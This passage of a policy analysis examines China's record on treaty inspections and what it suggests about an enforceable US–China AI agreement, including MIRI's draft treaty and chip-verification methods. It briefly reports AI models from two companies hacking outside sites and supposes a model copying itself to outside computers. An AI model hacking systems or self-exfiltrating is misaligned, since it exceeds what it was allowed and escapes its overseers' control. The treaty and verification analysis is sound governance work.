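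China's inspection duties are light as a result. Japan must put all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, while China gives the agency a list of civilian sites and the agency picks a few to inspect. China's weapons factories are off limits. Beijing still values the treaty. In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, called it a "cornerstone" and complained that a Japanese official wanted to discuss getting nuclear weapons, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). The case suggests that China can accept rules written by two rivals if those rules give it a privileged place, but it is a poor precedent for inspection.

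The Chemical Weapons Convention is a much better example. China had to declare its past weapons work and open ordinary chemical plants to inspectors. The inspectors have made hundreds of visits and usually give factories two to five days' notice.

China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention even though it had a recent reason to distrust American accusations. In 1993 American officials said that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks until a search in a Saudi port found nothing. During the treaty negotiations China argued for limits on short-notice "challenge" inspections because it feared that rivals would abuse them. The final text lets three-quarters of the treaty's executive council block such an inspection, and the inspected state can shield equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. No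 member is known to have requested a challenge inspection of China or any other state, although the US government has questioned in its reports whether China's declarations are complete.

China gave up little by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, since chemical weapons add almost nothing to the security of a country with nuclear missiles. In return, its rivals gave up their chemical weapons. Japan also had to pay for destroying the hundreds of thousands of chemical shells that its army had abandoned in China by 1945. A country that stayed out would have faced restrictions on trade in some chemicals. China and the United States both deposited their ratifications on April 25, 1997, four days before the convention took effect.

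China has been more wary of letting inspectors assign blame. In 2018 it voted against allowing the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In December 2024 it was one of nine states to oppose the UN General Assembly's annual resolution on the convention, which 161 states supported, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. The resolution condemned a chemical attack on Alexei Navalny in Russia and described Syria's chemical weapons declaration as incomplete. China's vote was probably more about protecting Russia and Syria than about inspections in China. Still, an enforceable AI treaty would need someone to decide whether a government had cheated, and China has resisted giving an inspectorate that job.

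The 1997 border agreement is the only case here in which China lets foreign officers inspect ordinary military units. China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan agreed to limit their forces within 100 kilometres of China's border with the other four to about 130,000 troops on each side. China no longer expected a war on that border by then, so the concession was smaller than it would have been in the 1970s.

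WTO membership has limited China's everyday legal freedom more than any of these arms treaties. A WTO panel can rule that a Chinese law breaks trade rules, and if China does not change the law, the country that won the case can get permission to impose tariffs in response. Other members have filed about fifty cases against China. When it has lost, China has usually changed the measure, though sometimes slowly or in a way that left room for something similar. For example, it dropped its export quotas on rare earths after a 2014 ruling, but in 2025 it restricted rare earth exports again through licences, which it justified on security grounds. A 2012 ruling required China to open its market for card payments, but Mastercard's Chinese venture did not begin processing domestic payments until 2024.

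China also accepted worse terms than other members. The others could review its compliance every year for most of its first decade of membership, and for fifteen years they could use methods that made it easier to impose anti-dumping duties on Chinese goods. Chinese leaders evidently thought access to foreign markets was worth accepting these terms.

China has partly given up an easy way to escape WTO rulings. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals court, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can stop the ruling from becoming final by appealing. In 2020 China joined the European Union and other members in a substitute appeals system, whose arbitrators ruled largely against China in a patent dispute in July 2025. This is good evidence that Beijing can prefer binding rulings to none. But China is a huge exporter that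 also wants to win cases against others, and the rulings concern money, which it can afford to lose occasionally.

### Refusals and reservations

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature, in September 1996. It had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would preserve a large American lead in test data. This is some evidence against the claim that China will never accept a limit while it is behind. However, China had spent the previous few years testing smaller warheads, and it signed two months after finishing. It seems to have accepted the limit once it had what it needed, while still far behind the United States. Beijing could similarly accept a limit on AI if it decided that a certain level of capability was enough.

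Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Nine countries, including these three, must ratify it before it can take effect. A worldwide network of stations, some of them in China, already monitors for explosions, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. In February 2026 an American official accused China of having carried out a secret test in 2020, which China denied. Had the treaty been in force, its 51-member council could have sent inspectors with 30 votes in favor. China had wanted a higher threshold when the treaty was negotiated. Sun defended the ban in October, saying the consensus against testing "must not be challenged", China Daily reports, but his statement did not move China closer to ratifying the treaty.

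China may reject a binding ruling on something it considers part of its territory, as it did in the South China Sea case. China joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, and in 2006 it used an option in the convention to exclude disputes about maritime boundaries, historic title and military activities from compulsory judgment. In 2013 the Philippines brought a case framed to avoid those exclusions. China argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction and refused to take part. In July 2016 the tribunal found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea. The convention makes such a ruling binding, but no body can enforce it. China called the ruling null and void and still does.

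Other great powers have also rejected rulings of this kind. The United States refused to comply in 1986, when the International Court of Justice found that it had illegally supported rebels in Nicaragua. So China's refusal is evidence less about China in particular than about how large countries respond when they lose on security questions in a court that cannot enforce its rulings. China might likewise reject a foreign ruling that a Chinese company must shut down its best AI model, so a treaty would need penalties that do not depend on China's consent.

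Nuclear arms talks are the closest parallel to an AI negotiation, because the United States is ahead and wants China to accept limits. In 2020 American negotiators put Chinese flags in front of empty seats at their talks with Russia in Vienna. Fu Cong, then China's top arms control official, said that China would be happy to join if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. China began separate talks with the United States in November 2023 but suspended them in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and American officials want China in any successor. Sun did not sound interested in October, when he accused the United States of seeking "absolute strategic superiority".

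By common estimates, the United States has about six times as many usable nuclear warheads as China, close to its sevenfold lead in AI computing power. Despite these similar ratios, China has more reason to seek limits on American AI than on American missiles. A few hundred warheads are enough to deter an attack as long as the enemy cannot find them all, so China loses little by staying out of arms talks and could lose a lot by telling inspectors where its missiles are. AI has no known equivalent of a small, hidden arsenal. A country with a small share of the world's chips might not be able to deter a rival with far more, and large data centres are hard to hide.

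China sometimes proposes binding arms treaties. It and Russia put forward a draft treaty against weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 123 to 52 for an early start to work based on the draft, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The draft has no inspection system and leaves verification for a possible later agreement. A year before that vote, China abstained on a separate resolution that called for space measures with effective verification. That resolution was aimed partly at suspected Russian plans for a nuclear weapon in orbit, so China may have abstained for Russia's sake. Even so, the draft is consistent with China wanting binding rules on American weapons more than it wants verification.

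The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and China has long called for a return to negotiations on a verification protocol. The United States abandoned those negotiations in 2001. China was cautious about intrusive inspections during the talks, though, and it risks little by supporting a protocol while the United States opposes one.

### Autonomous weapons

China's position on autonomous weapons looks strict until one reads its definition. In papers for UN talks in Geneva, China has said that states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have five features:

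- they are lethal;
- they work without any human intervention or control throughout a task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill indiscriminately;
- they can learn and expand their abilities in ways that people did not expect.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics in China's definition, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy. A drone that chose and killed its own targets would escape the ban if its operator could switch it off. China regards highly autonomous weapons as acceptable if people keep control of them and can suspend them. It said in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development. A ban on use alone would not restrict laboratories or factories, so inspectors would have little to visit.

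China has also been reluctant to support UN resolutions on the subject. The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions, taken from General Assembly records, the United Nations' summary of the 2023 committee vote and Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

| | For | Against | Abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous weapons, committee vote, November 2023** | 164 | 5 | 8 | Abstained |
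| **Autonomous weapons, December 2024** | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained |
| **Autonomous weapons, December 2025** | 164 | 6 | 7 | Abstained |
| **AI in the military domain, December 2025** | 167 | 5 | 5 | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| **AI in nuclear command, December 2025** | 118 | 9 | 44 | Did not oppose |

None of these resolutions is binding or provides for inspections. The 2025 text on autonomous weapons called on governments to finish a list of elements for a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations", but it did not start treaty negotiations. *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, called this approach modest and noted that 42 states had already said they were ready to negotiate.

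The texts on which China abstained imposed hardly any burden, so burden doesn't easily explain the abstentions. China prefers to handle the subject in the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Those talks work by consensus, so any member can block a decision, whereas the General Assembly can outvote China.

Those talks made a little progress in 2026. On September 5 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November António Guterres urged governments to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). They agreed instead to keep talking for two more years, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more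 talks* (2026), an Associated Press story. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia left open whether any future rules would be binding. China let both decisions through, but it only had to not object. As long as the United States and Russia are willing to take the blame for opposing binding rules, nobody can tell whether China would accept one.

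The United States is often less supportive of multilateral rules on military AI than China is. The American delegation opposed the 2025 UN resolution on AI in the military domain because it "risks starting down" a path to global governance (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution only encouraged cooperation and arranged three days of discussion. The United States stayed away from that discussion in June 2026, and Russia rejected any binding measure there (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

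### The military AI summits

China used to sign the declarations issued at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) but has since stopped. The declarations are voluntary, with no inspectors or penalties.

At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, China joined about 60 states, including the United States, in endorsing a general call for responsible military use of AI. It did not join the more detailed declaration that Washington launched the same week, which 55 countries had endorsed by early 2025, according to Camp and Bachman. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that was more specific about human control. China attended but did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the summit's declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among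 them, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation in Spain, gave a speech consistent with the declaration. Li called for weapons to remain under human control and for governments to give up the pursuit of absolute military advantage. The foreign ministry's summary also says that China will "advance military intelligentization" without engaging in an arms race.

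Geopolitechs summarises the reasons that Jin Liang, a reporter for the party newspaper Beijing Daily, gave for China's refusal to sign the declaration. Jin argued that the declaration was vague, did nothing to offset the advantages of countries that had started early, and could entrench Western dominance. Jin wrote that China was catching up quickly in military AI and needed to keep room for its own research and deployment. Jin also thought that the declaration had too little binding force to be worth signing, and that any rules would be extremely hard to verify because military AI involves closely held secrets.

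Jin does not speak for the government, but Jin's unusually candid argument about catching up supports the catch-up reading. The argument is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the declaration was too weak. If even a voluntary text could threaten China's room to develop weapons, an inspected treaty would threaten it far more. If China had really objected to the declaration's weakness, it could have proposed something stronger, as it did for space weapons, but it apparently did not.

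### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it gave neither side a right to inspect the other's command systems.

The Seoul blueprint had included much the same principle two months before Lima. China declined to join about 60 states in endorsing the blueprint, but then accepted the principle with the United States alone. This modestly supports the view that Beijing prefers to deal directly with Washington. But the blueprint covered many other subjects, and Beijing may have objected to those, or to American allies organising the summit.

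The UN vote in December 2025 weakens the contrast. The General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, and the nine countries that voted against included the United States, Russia, Britain and France. Of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only China did not oppose the text, although the UN's summary does not show whether it voted in favour or abstained. China at least did not treat the subject as a matter only for itself and the United States.

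China gave up very little by accepting the principle, because no general wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake. Letting inspectors confirm compliance would be a bigger concession, since they would need to see how Chinese commanders receive warnings and pass on orders.

### When China accepts inspection

China has tended to accept inspection where secrecy and freedom of action matter little to it. It gave up chemical weapons it hardly needed and troop deployments on a quiet border. Most designs for an AI treaty with data centre inspections would not meet that condition. China's leaders expect AI to drive the economy and the armed forces, and a single data centre might hold both a company's best model and a ministry's records. The risk of theft is also greater than at a chemical plant, because a dishonest inspector who copied a model's parameters would have most of what makes it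 valuable.

Designers could make inspections less intrusive by limiting what inspectors learn. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes audits that would show whether chips were in use without revealing what they were computing. If such methods worked, a data centre inspection might expose less than a visit to a chemical plant. Chinese officials would still have to believe that they worked, and the memory of the Yinhe affair is likely to make that difficult.

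The Non-Proliferation Treaty appealed to China because it gave China privileged status, and Washington could offer something similar in AI. The two countries would keep the most advanced systems, and others would accept inspections in exchange for access. Inspections of China would be light, but so would inspections of the United States, so the arrangement would give Beijing little protection against an American breakout. It would also make China a defender of the kind of monopoly it once denounced. Some Western proposals would instead place China among the states that must qualify for access. Belfield suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states with certified safety rules could import advanced chips, alongside an American-led project that would seek agreements with adversaries in its last phase. China would then be applying to join an arrangement founded by its rivals. It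 waited more than twenty years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though that treaty already recognised it as a nuclear power.

Equal rules matter less to China than its diplomats suggest. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the border agreement both had them, but China wanted market access enough to join the WTO on unequal terms. In arms talks, equal treatment has not been enough, because China wants the larger powers to cut their arsenals first. An AI treaty with identical inspection rules would be easy to write, but Beijing would probably care more about whether the limits let it catch up.

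The WTO also shows how much a country will concede for a benefit that only members get. Access to advanced chips is the obvious equivalent for an AI agreement. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. With so few suppliers, access could be limited to members, which could make membership very valuable. But the offer loses value as Huawei's chips improve, and Washington would have to promise not to withdraw it in the next dispute. After the tighter chip rules of November 2026, Chinese negotiators would want that promise in a form an American president could not easily cancel.

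American participation is probably necessary as well. China and the United States ratified the chemical weapons treaty on the same day. They also signed the nuclear test ban treaty on the same day, and neither has ratified it. China did join the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, a year after Trump announced that the United States would not be bound by it. But that treaty requires members to control and report their arms exports and does not provide for inspections. Opening data centres to inspectors would require much more of China, and the Trump administration has shown no interest in opening American ones.

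### How much these cases can show

There are few cases to judge by, and China accepted nearly all of its inspection duties between the late 1980s and the early 2000s, when it was poorer, wanted to join international institutions and had less to hide. Under Xi it has not joined a new arms treaty with inspectors. This could mean it has become less willing, but few such treaties have been available to any country, and the United States and Russia have abandoned several of their own.

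With seven cases and five conditions, a rule could also easily fit by accident. The Chemical Weapons Convention met most of the conditions. China gave up little strategically, the rules applied equally to all members, countries outside the treaty lost trade, and the United States joined, so the case cannot show which of these persuaded Beijing. Different cases could also have given a different impression. In climate talks, for example, China resisted international checks on its emissions for years, then accepted a softer review under the 2015 Paris Agreement, whose terms call for it to be "non-intrusive" and to respect national sovereignty.

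An AI treaty would probably meet some conditions and fail others, and none of these cases has the same mix. The test ban is the closest, because it covers a military technology that matters to China and would let foreign inspectors look for cheating. If China ratified it before the United States did, that would suggest Beijing is more willing to accept inspection in important military fields, and less dependent on American participation, than its record so far implies.

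## What each reading implies for negotiations

Negotiators have to decide how to approach China about AI before they know whether it will ratify the test ban. They have to choose who writes the first draft of an agreement, and that choice affects what Beijing could accept. Drafting could begin at the UN, in talks between the United States and China that others join later, or among other states that set terms and then invite the two powers.

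### Three routes to an agreement

| | Universal UN process | US–China core that later admits others | Coalition of other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who drafts** | All UN members | American and Chinese officials | Governments such as Britain, perhaps with large developing countries |
| **Who can block** | Any state, if the talks need consensus | The United States or China | Coalition members, though either power can refuse to join |
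| **Who inspects** | An international agency | Each power inspects the other | The coalition's AI institutes or a new agency |
| **Chinese objections it meets** | Great powers should not own AI, and rules should be equal | China should have a veto, and American companies should face limits | Washington should not write the rules |
| **Chinese objections it leaves** | American companies might escape, and American allies might outvote China | It looks like a G2 | The members with the most expertise are American allies |

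The UN route is closest to what Chinese officials ask for, but it could produce a treaty that the most important countries ignore. At a conference that the General Assembly had called, 122 states voted in 2017 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state took part. A consensus rule avoids this problem but lets any member stop the talks. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus and has not agreed on a treaty since it finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992.

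Negotiations could start in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all governments. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, along with a scientific panel to inform it. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), lists both among recent international efforts that it calls "mostly disjointed and reactive". Like WAICO, the Dialogue covers only civilian AI, so governments can't use it to negotiate over a decisive military advantage.

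Talks between two rivals can lead to a worldwide treaty. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data on their chemical weapons and to try out inspections at each other's sites, and in 1990 they agreed to stop making the weapons. Two years later the Conference on Disarmament, which included China, completed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Beijing could similarly describe an AI deal with Washington as a trial for rules that all countries would then negotiate. That would partly answer the charge that it had joined a G2, provided the other countries had real power to change the text.

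A coalition of other states can move quickly because it doesn't need either power's permission. Canada and like-minded governments wrote the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines this way, and about 160 states joined, though the United States, China and Russia never did. The treaty still did some good, because each country that gives up mines makes some fields safer. But an AI treaty without the United States and China would cover few of the companies that build the most advanced models, so its members would need some leverage, such as control over the Dutch machines used to make AI chips and the South Korean memory that goes into them.

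Belfield describes how a coalition could grow into an inspectorate. Allied AI safety institutes would begin by testing models together, then agree on safeguards, monitor compliance, and finally try out data centre inspections. But the United States would lead his coalition, so Beijing would probably see it as another form of chip controls.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is trying something between a coalition and a UN process. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both China and the United States, in 2027. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, according to a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

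- People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Andy Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presents Britain as an honest broker. The government is prioritising an international agreement over a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

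The G20 suits China in some ways. India, Brazil and Indonesia belong to it, so an agreement there would not look like a deal between two great powers, and members normally decide by consensus. China could accept the first, second and fourth guardrails with little change to what its officials already say. The third is more demanding, because independent experts would need access to Chinese developers. Britain is a close American intelligence partner, so Chinese officials might suspect that experts from its institute would share what they learned with Washington.

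G20 agreements are not binding, so even if every member endorsed the compact, it would become an enforceable treaty only if governments later added penalties and a way to check one another's compliance.

### An enforceable treaty run by two powers

MIRI's technical governance team has written a complete draft of a much stronger agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement would stop work towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which the team thinks could take decades. Any state could join, but two would run it.

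An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Both would have to agree to every new decision. The Council would choose the head of the technical body that did the daily work, and either country could veto that body's decisions. In an urgent case, the head could change the limits alone, but only for thirty days. Other states could suggest amendments, which the Council could ignore, but any it adopted would bind everyone. The two powers could add members to the Council.

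The draft limits training runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The developer declares its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve in writing |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
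| More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on a model that already exists | Banned |

Sixteen H100 chips running at full speed would take about a week to reach the lowest threshold and two years to reach the banned level. A cluster of 100,000 would reach the banned level in less than three hours. The draft therefore requires owners to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the requirement would affect few hobbyists.

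The ban is strict enough that no company could train a model like DeepSeek's R1 from scratch without an exemption, though people could keep using existing models. The draft estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train R1, which it released in January 2025.

A limit on computing power would become less effective as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit would achieve as much in three years as one 27 times larger does today. The draft therefore also restricts research on better general training methods, ways to spread training over many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A division of the technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring.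 Americans and Chinese would interview researchers and could place auditors inside some organisations.

Each power would run its own verification, using satellites, intelligence and informants as well as inspections, so neither would have to rely on the technical body's findings. The technical body would also have to give both powers everything it learned. Scher and colleagues consider this essential because they expect little trust between the two governments.

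### What China would gain and lose under the draft

China would gain formal equality with the United States, which no other country would have. It could veto changes to the limits, and its inspectors could stop a medium-sized training run in California. The limits would also apply to American companies immediately, which China cannot achieve through WAICO. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI development.

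But the restrictions on chip research would make it hard for China to end its dependence on foreign chips. Huawei might need permission to improve its chips, or be barred from improving them, while the United States would keep its large advantage in computing power for running existing models. A Chinese government that cared mainly about catching up would object to this more than to the inspectors.

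Enforcement under the AI draft is also weaker than it first appears. A short-notice "challenge" inspection needs the consent of the whole Council, so the United States could veto an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no single member can stop such an inspection. The AI draft also requires the Council's agreement to declare a violation, and its voting rules do not exclude the accused member.

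If the Council could not agree, a member could still act alone. The draft allows "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres, when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Members are supposed to try sanctions and other measures first, unless the case is urgent. They also promise not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression or retaliate for it. China would gain the same right, but it would be agreeing in advance that the United States might lawfully bomb a Chinese data centre. Few governments would give up that much legal sovereignty, and the right to act alone is worth more to the country with the stronger armed forces.

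A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and then surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. These terms would protect China against an American withdrawal if anyone could make Washington comply, but if China left, it would also have to dismantle an industry it has spent years building.

MIRI's draft would give China both an enforceable treaty and a duopoly with the United States, so the two options overlap. An Indonesian company, for example, could not carry out a medium-sized training run without written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. A Chinese official who wanted protection from an American breakout might find this attractive, while one who cared about China's standing with developing countries would have trouble defending it. The two powers could reduce the difficulty by giving Brazil, India or others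 seats on the Council from the start, but under the consensus rule each new member would also get a veto.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the draft soon. They outline a sequence that begins with joint statements, including a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. Secure communication channels, confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs follow, and only then limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is one of the earlier steps, so the two governments have completed very little of the sequence.

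### Checking compliance with fewer inspectors

How much legal sovereignty China would give up depends partly on the verification method. The table compares the main methods that Scher and Thiergart examined, starting with those that need the least foreign presence in China. The first row covers satellites, which they treat as a supplement to tracking chips.

| Method | What happens in China | What outsiders learn | Main weakness |
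|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellites** | Nothing | Where large data centres are | They miss small sites and can't show what chips are doing |
| **Location signals from chips** | Chips answer messages from distant servers | Roughly where each chip is | An owner who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
| **Slow outside connections** | Inspectors check the cabling and monitor the site | How the chips are connected, but no code | Better training methods might need less communication |
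| **Secure processors attached to chips** | Engineers install and check them | Whether the work matches what the owner declared | They still need development |
| **Counting chips on site** | Inspectors visit and install cameras | How many chips a site has | It does not show what the chips are doing |
| **Repeating part of the declared work** | The owner sends samples to a data centre that both sides trust | Possibly some code and data | Both sides would have to trust the same data centre |

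The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within a few thousandths of a second can't be in Beijing. Timing the replies to several servers narrows down where the chip is. The other side doesn't have to send anyone into China and needs to learn only the chip's general area.

Slow outside connections work because large training runs need much more network capacity than answering questions does. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates to the model, while a chatbot sends users only text. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else could answer questions but could not usefully join a large training run elsewhere. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to read the company's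 code.

Of the methods that track individual chips, location signals intrude least on China's legal sovereignty. They could still threaten its effective sovereignty, because China would have to trust that hardware reporting to foreigners has no other functions. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Scher and colleagues mention an option that would make such fears reasonable, in which each power could permanently shut down the other's chips if it left the agreement.

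Limiting connection speeds is probably a better opening offer to China than location signals, even though inspectors would have to visit. Both sides can understand how a cable works, and Chinese engineers could supply and install the equipment while inspectors watched. A test at one declared data centre in each country would expose much less than MIRI's full draft agreement, under which developers would be asked for their training code and data.

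Most of these verification methods are not ready. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but that many other methods needed years of research. Until the methods are ready, inspectors would need more access to make up for the missing technology, and that is what Beijing is least likely to give.

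### What Washington will allow

The United States could defeat any of the three routes even if China wanted an enforceable treaty. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that Washington would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel writes reports and can't regulate. A government that opposes such a panel is very unlikely to let UN inspectors into American data centres.

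Trump took much the same position in Shenzhen on November 19. He warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quotes him telling other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, interprets the White House's 2025 AI plan as dismissing international governance efforts as "anti-American". The plan is somewhat milder, though the difference would hardly reassure China. It supports working with like-minded countries, and objects to burdensome rules and to Chinese influence over standards.

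There is more room for narrow agreements on security. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the administration's approach to AI as voluntary and focused on security and adoption. A deal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists could fit that approach, and Trump has said he favours minimum guardrails. Some American companies would go further. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes Anthropic as supporting a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". In July Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had hacked outside sites. The companies paused training on new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening safeguards.

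American law would be an obstacle even under a friendlier president. The Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, so 34 senators can stop one. A president can make an executive agreement without that vote, but the next president can usually cancel it. A Chinese negotiator would therefore have good reason to ask for terms that are hard to abandon, such as the surrender of chips in MIRI's draft. Those terms would be the hardest to get through the Senate.

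American opposition also makes China's own preferences harder to judge, because Xi can call for global rules knowing that Trump will reject them.

### Whether distrust rules out a deal

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, analysts disagreed about how much to expect. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, titled a 2026 piece *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* and added "Don't count them out either". It saw reason to pay attention because fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. A few days later, ChinaTechNews ran a more pessimistic article under a headline predicting that "deep mutual distrust" would defeat cooperation.

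The pessimistic case rests on specific complaints as well as general hostility. On September 8 the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry defended the practice as normal in the industry. American officials also allege that China sends spies to unofficial meetings of academics and retired officials. Seth Center, who led the American team in the 2024 talks, said that China's "scripted" diplomacy did not suit a subject as new and changeable as AI.

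Chinese distrust has older sources too. In *MAD problem*, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment explains that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century have made officials wary of deals that might lock it into second place. Some people in China also suspect that requests for safety data are a way to steal technology.

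The pessimists' forecast was mostly right, since the September summit did not produce the working group that American officials had wanted. The Atlantic Council's position was cautious enough to be consistent with that result too.

Distrust does not make a treaty impossible, since governments that trusted each other would have little need for inspectors. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact would consist of shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, neither of which requires trust. For example, both governments might agree in advance that a model which copies itself to outside computers must go offline until outside experts have examined it. They would need to agree on whether the copying had happened, but not on each other's motives.

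Distrust also extends to verification. If Beijing thinks inspectors are spies and Washington thinks the same of Chinese scientists, a proposal for more inspection can make both more suspicious. This favours methods that reveal little, and small trials that either side can end. Thorbecke suggests an even more modest aim, that each government learn what the other fears and how it is responding. She would also keep the talks separate from trade disputes, which would be difficult for China given its past demands for looser chip controls.

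Sam Altman said in September that an agreement would be "like a one-page document". That may be true of a statement of principles, but MIRI's draft agreement has fifteen articles and still leaves many definitions to unwritten annexes.

China could make negotiation easier by deciding who speaks for it. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing says China might be ready to set up a party "leading group" on AI, according to ChinaTechNews. The party uses such groups, which Xi often chairs, to centralise decisions that involve several agencies. A leading group on AI would let Chinese negotiators make commitments, but Beijing could also use it to speed up AI development. Its creation therefore would not show which reading was correct.

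### What China would accept under each reading

The table shows how China would probably respond to four offers. It assumes that the United States would accept the same terms.

| | UN talks without inspection | Bilateral incident channel | US–China core with mutual inspection | Universal treaty with equal inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding-treaty reading** | Yes, as a first step | Yes, because it reduces the risk of war | Probably, if other states could join and help to enforce it | Yes, if the limits let China catch up |
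| **Forum reading** | Yes, because this is what China wants | Yes, because it costs little | No, because it lets in inspectors and looks like a G2 | No, though China might praise the idea and try to weaken the inspections |
| **Direct-deal reading** | Yes, to keep other countries friendly | Yes, as a start | Yes, if China also gets something it wants, such as chips | Probably not, because China would lose its special position |
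| **Catch-up reading** | Yes, because it gains time | Yes, because it limits nothing | Not yet, unless the limits leave room to catch up | Not yet, for the same reason |

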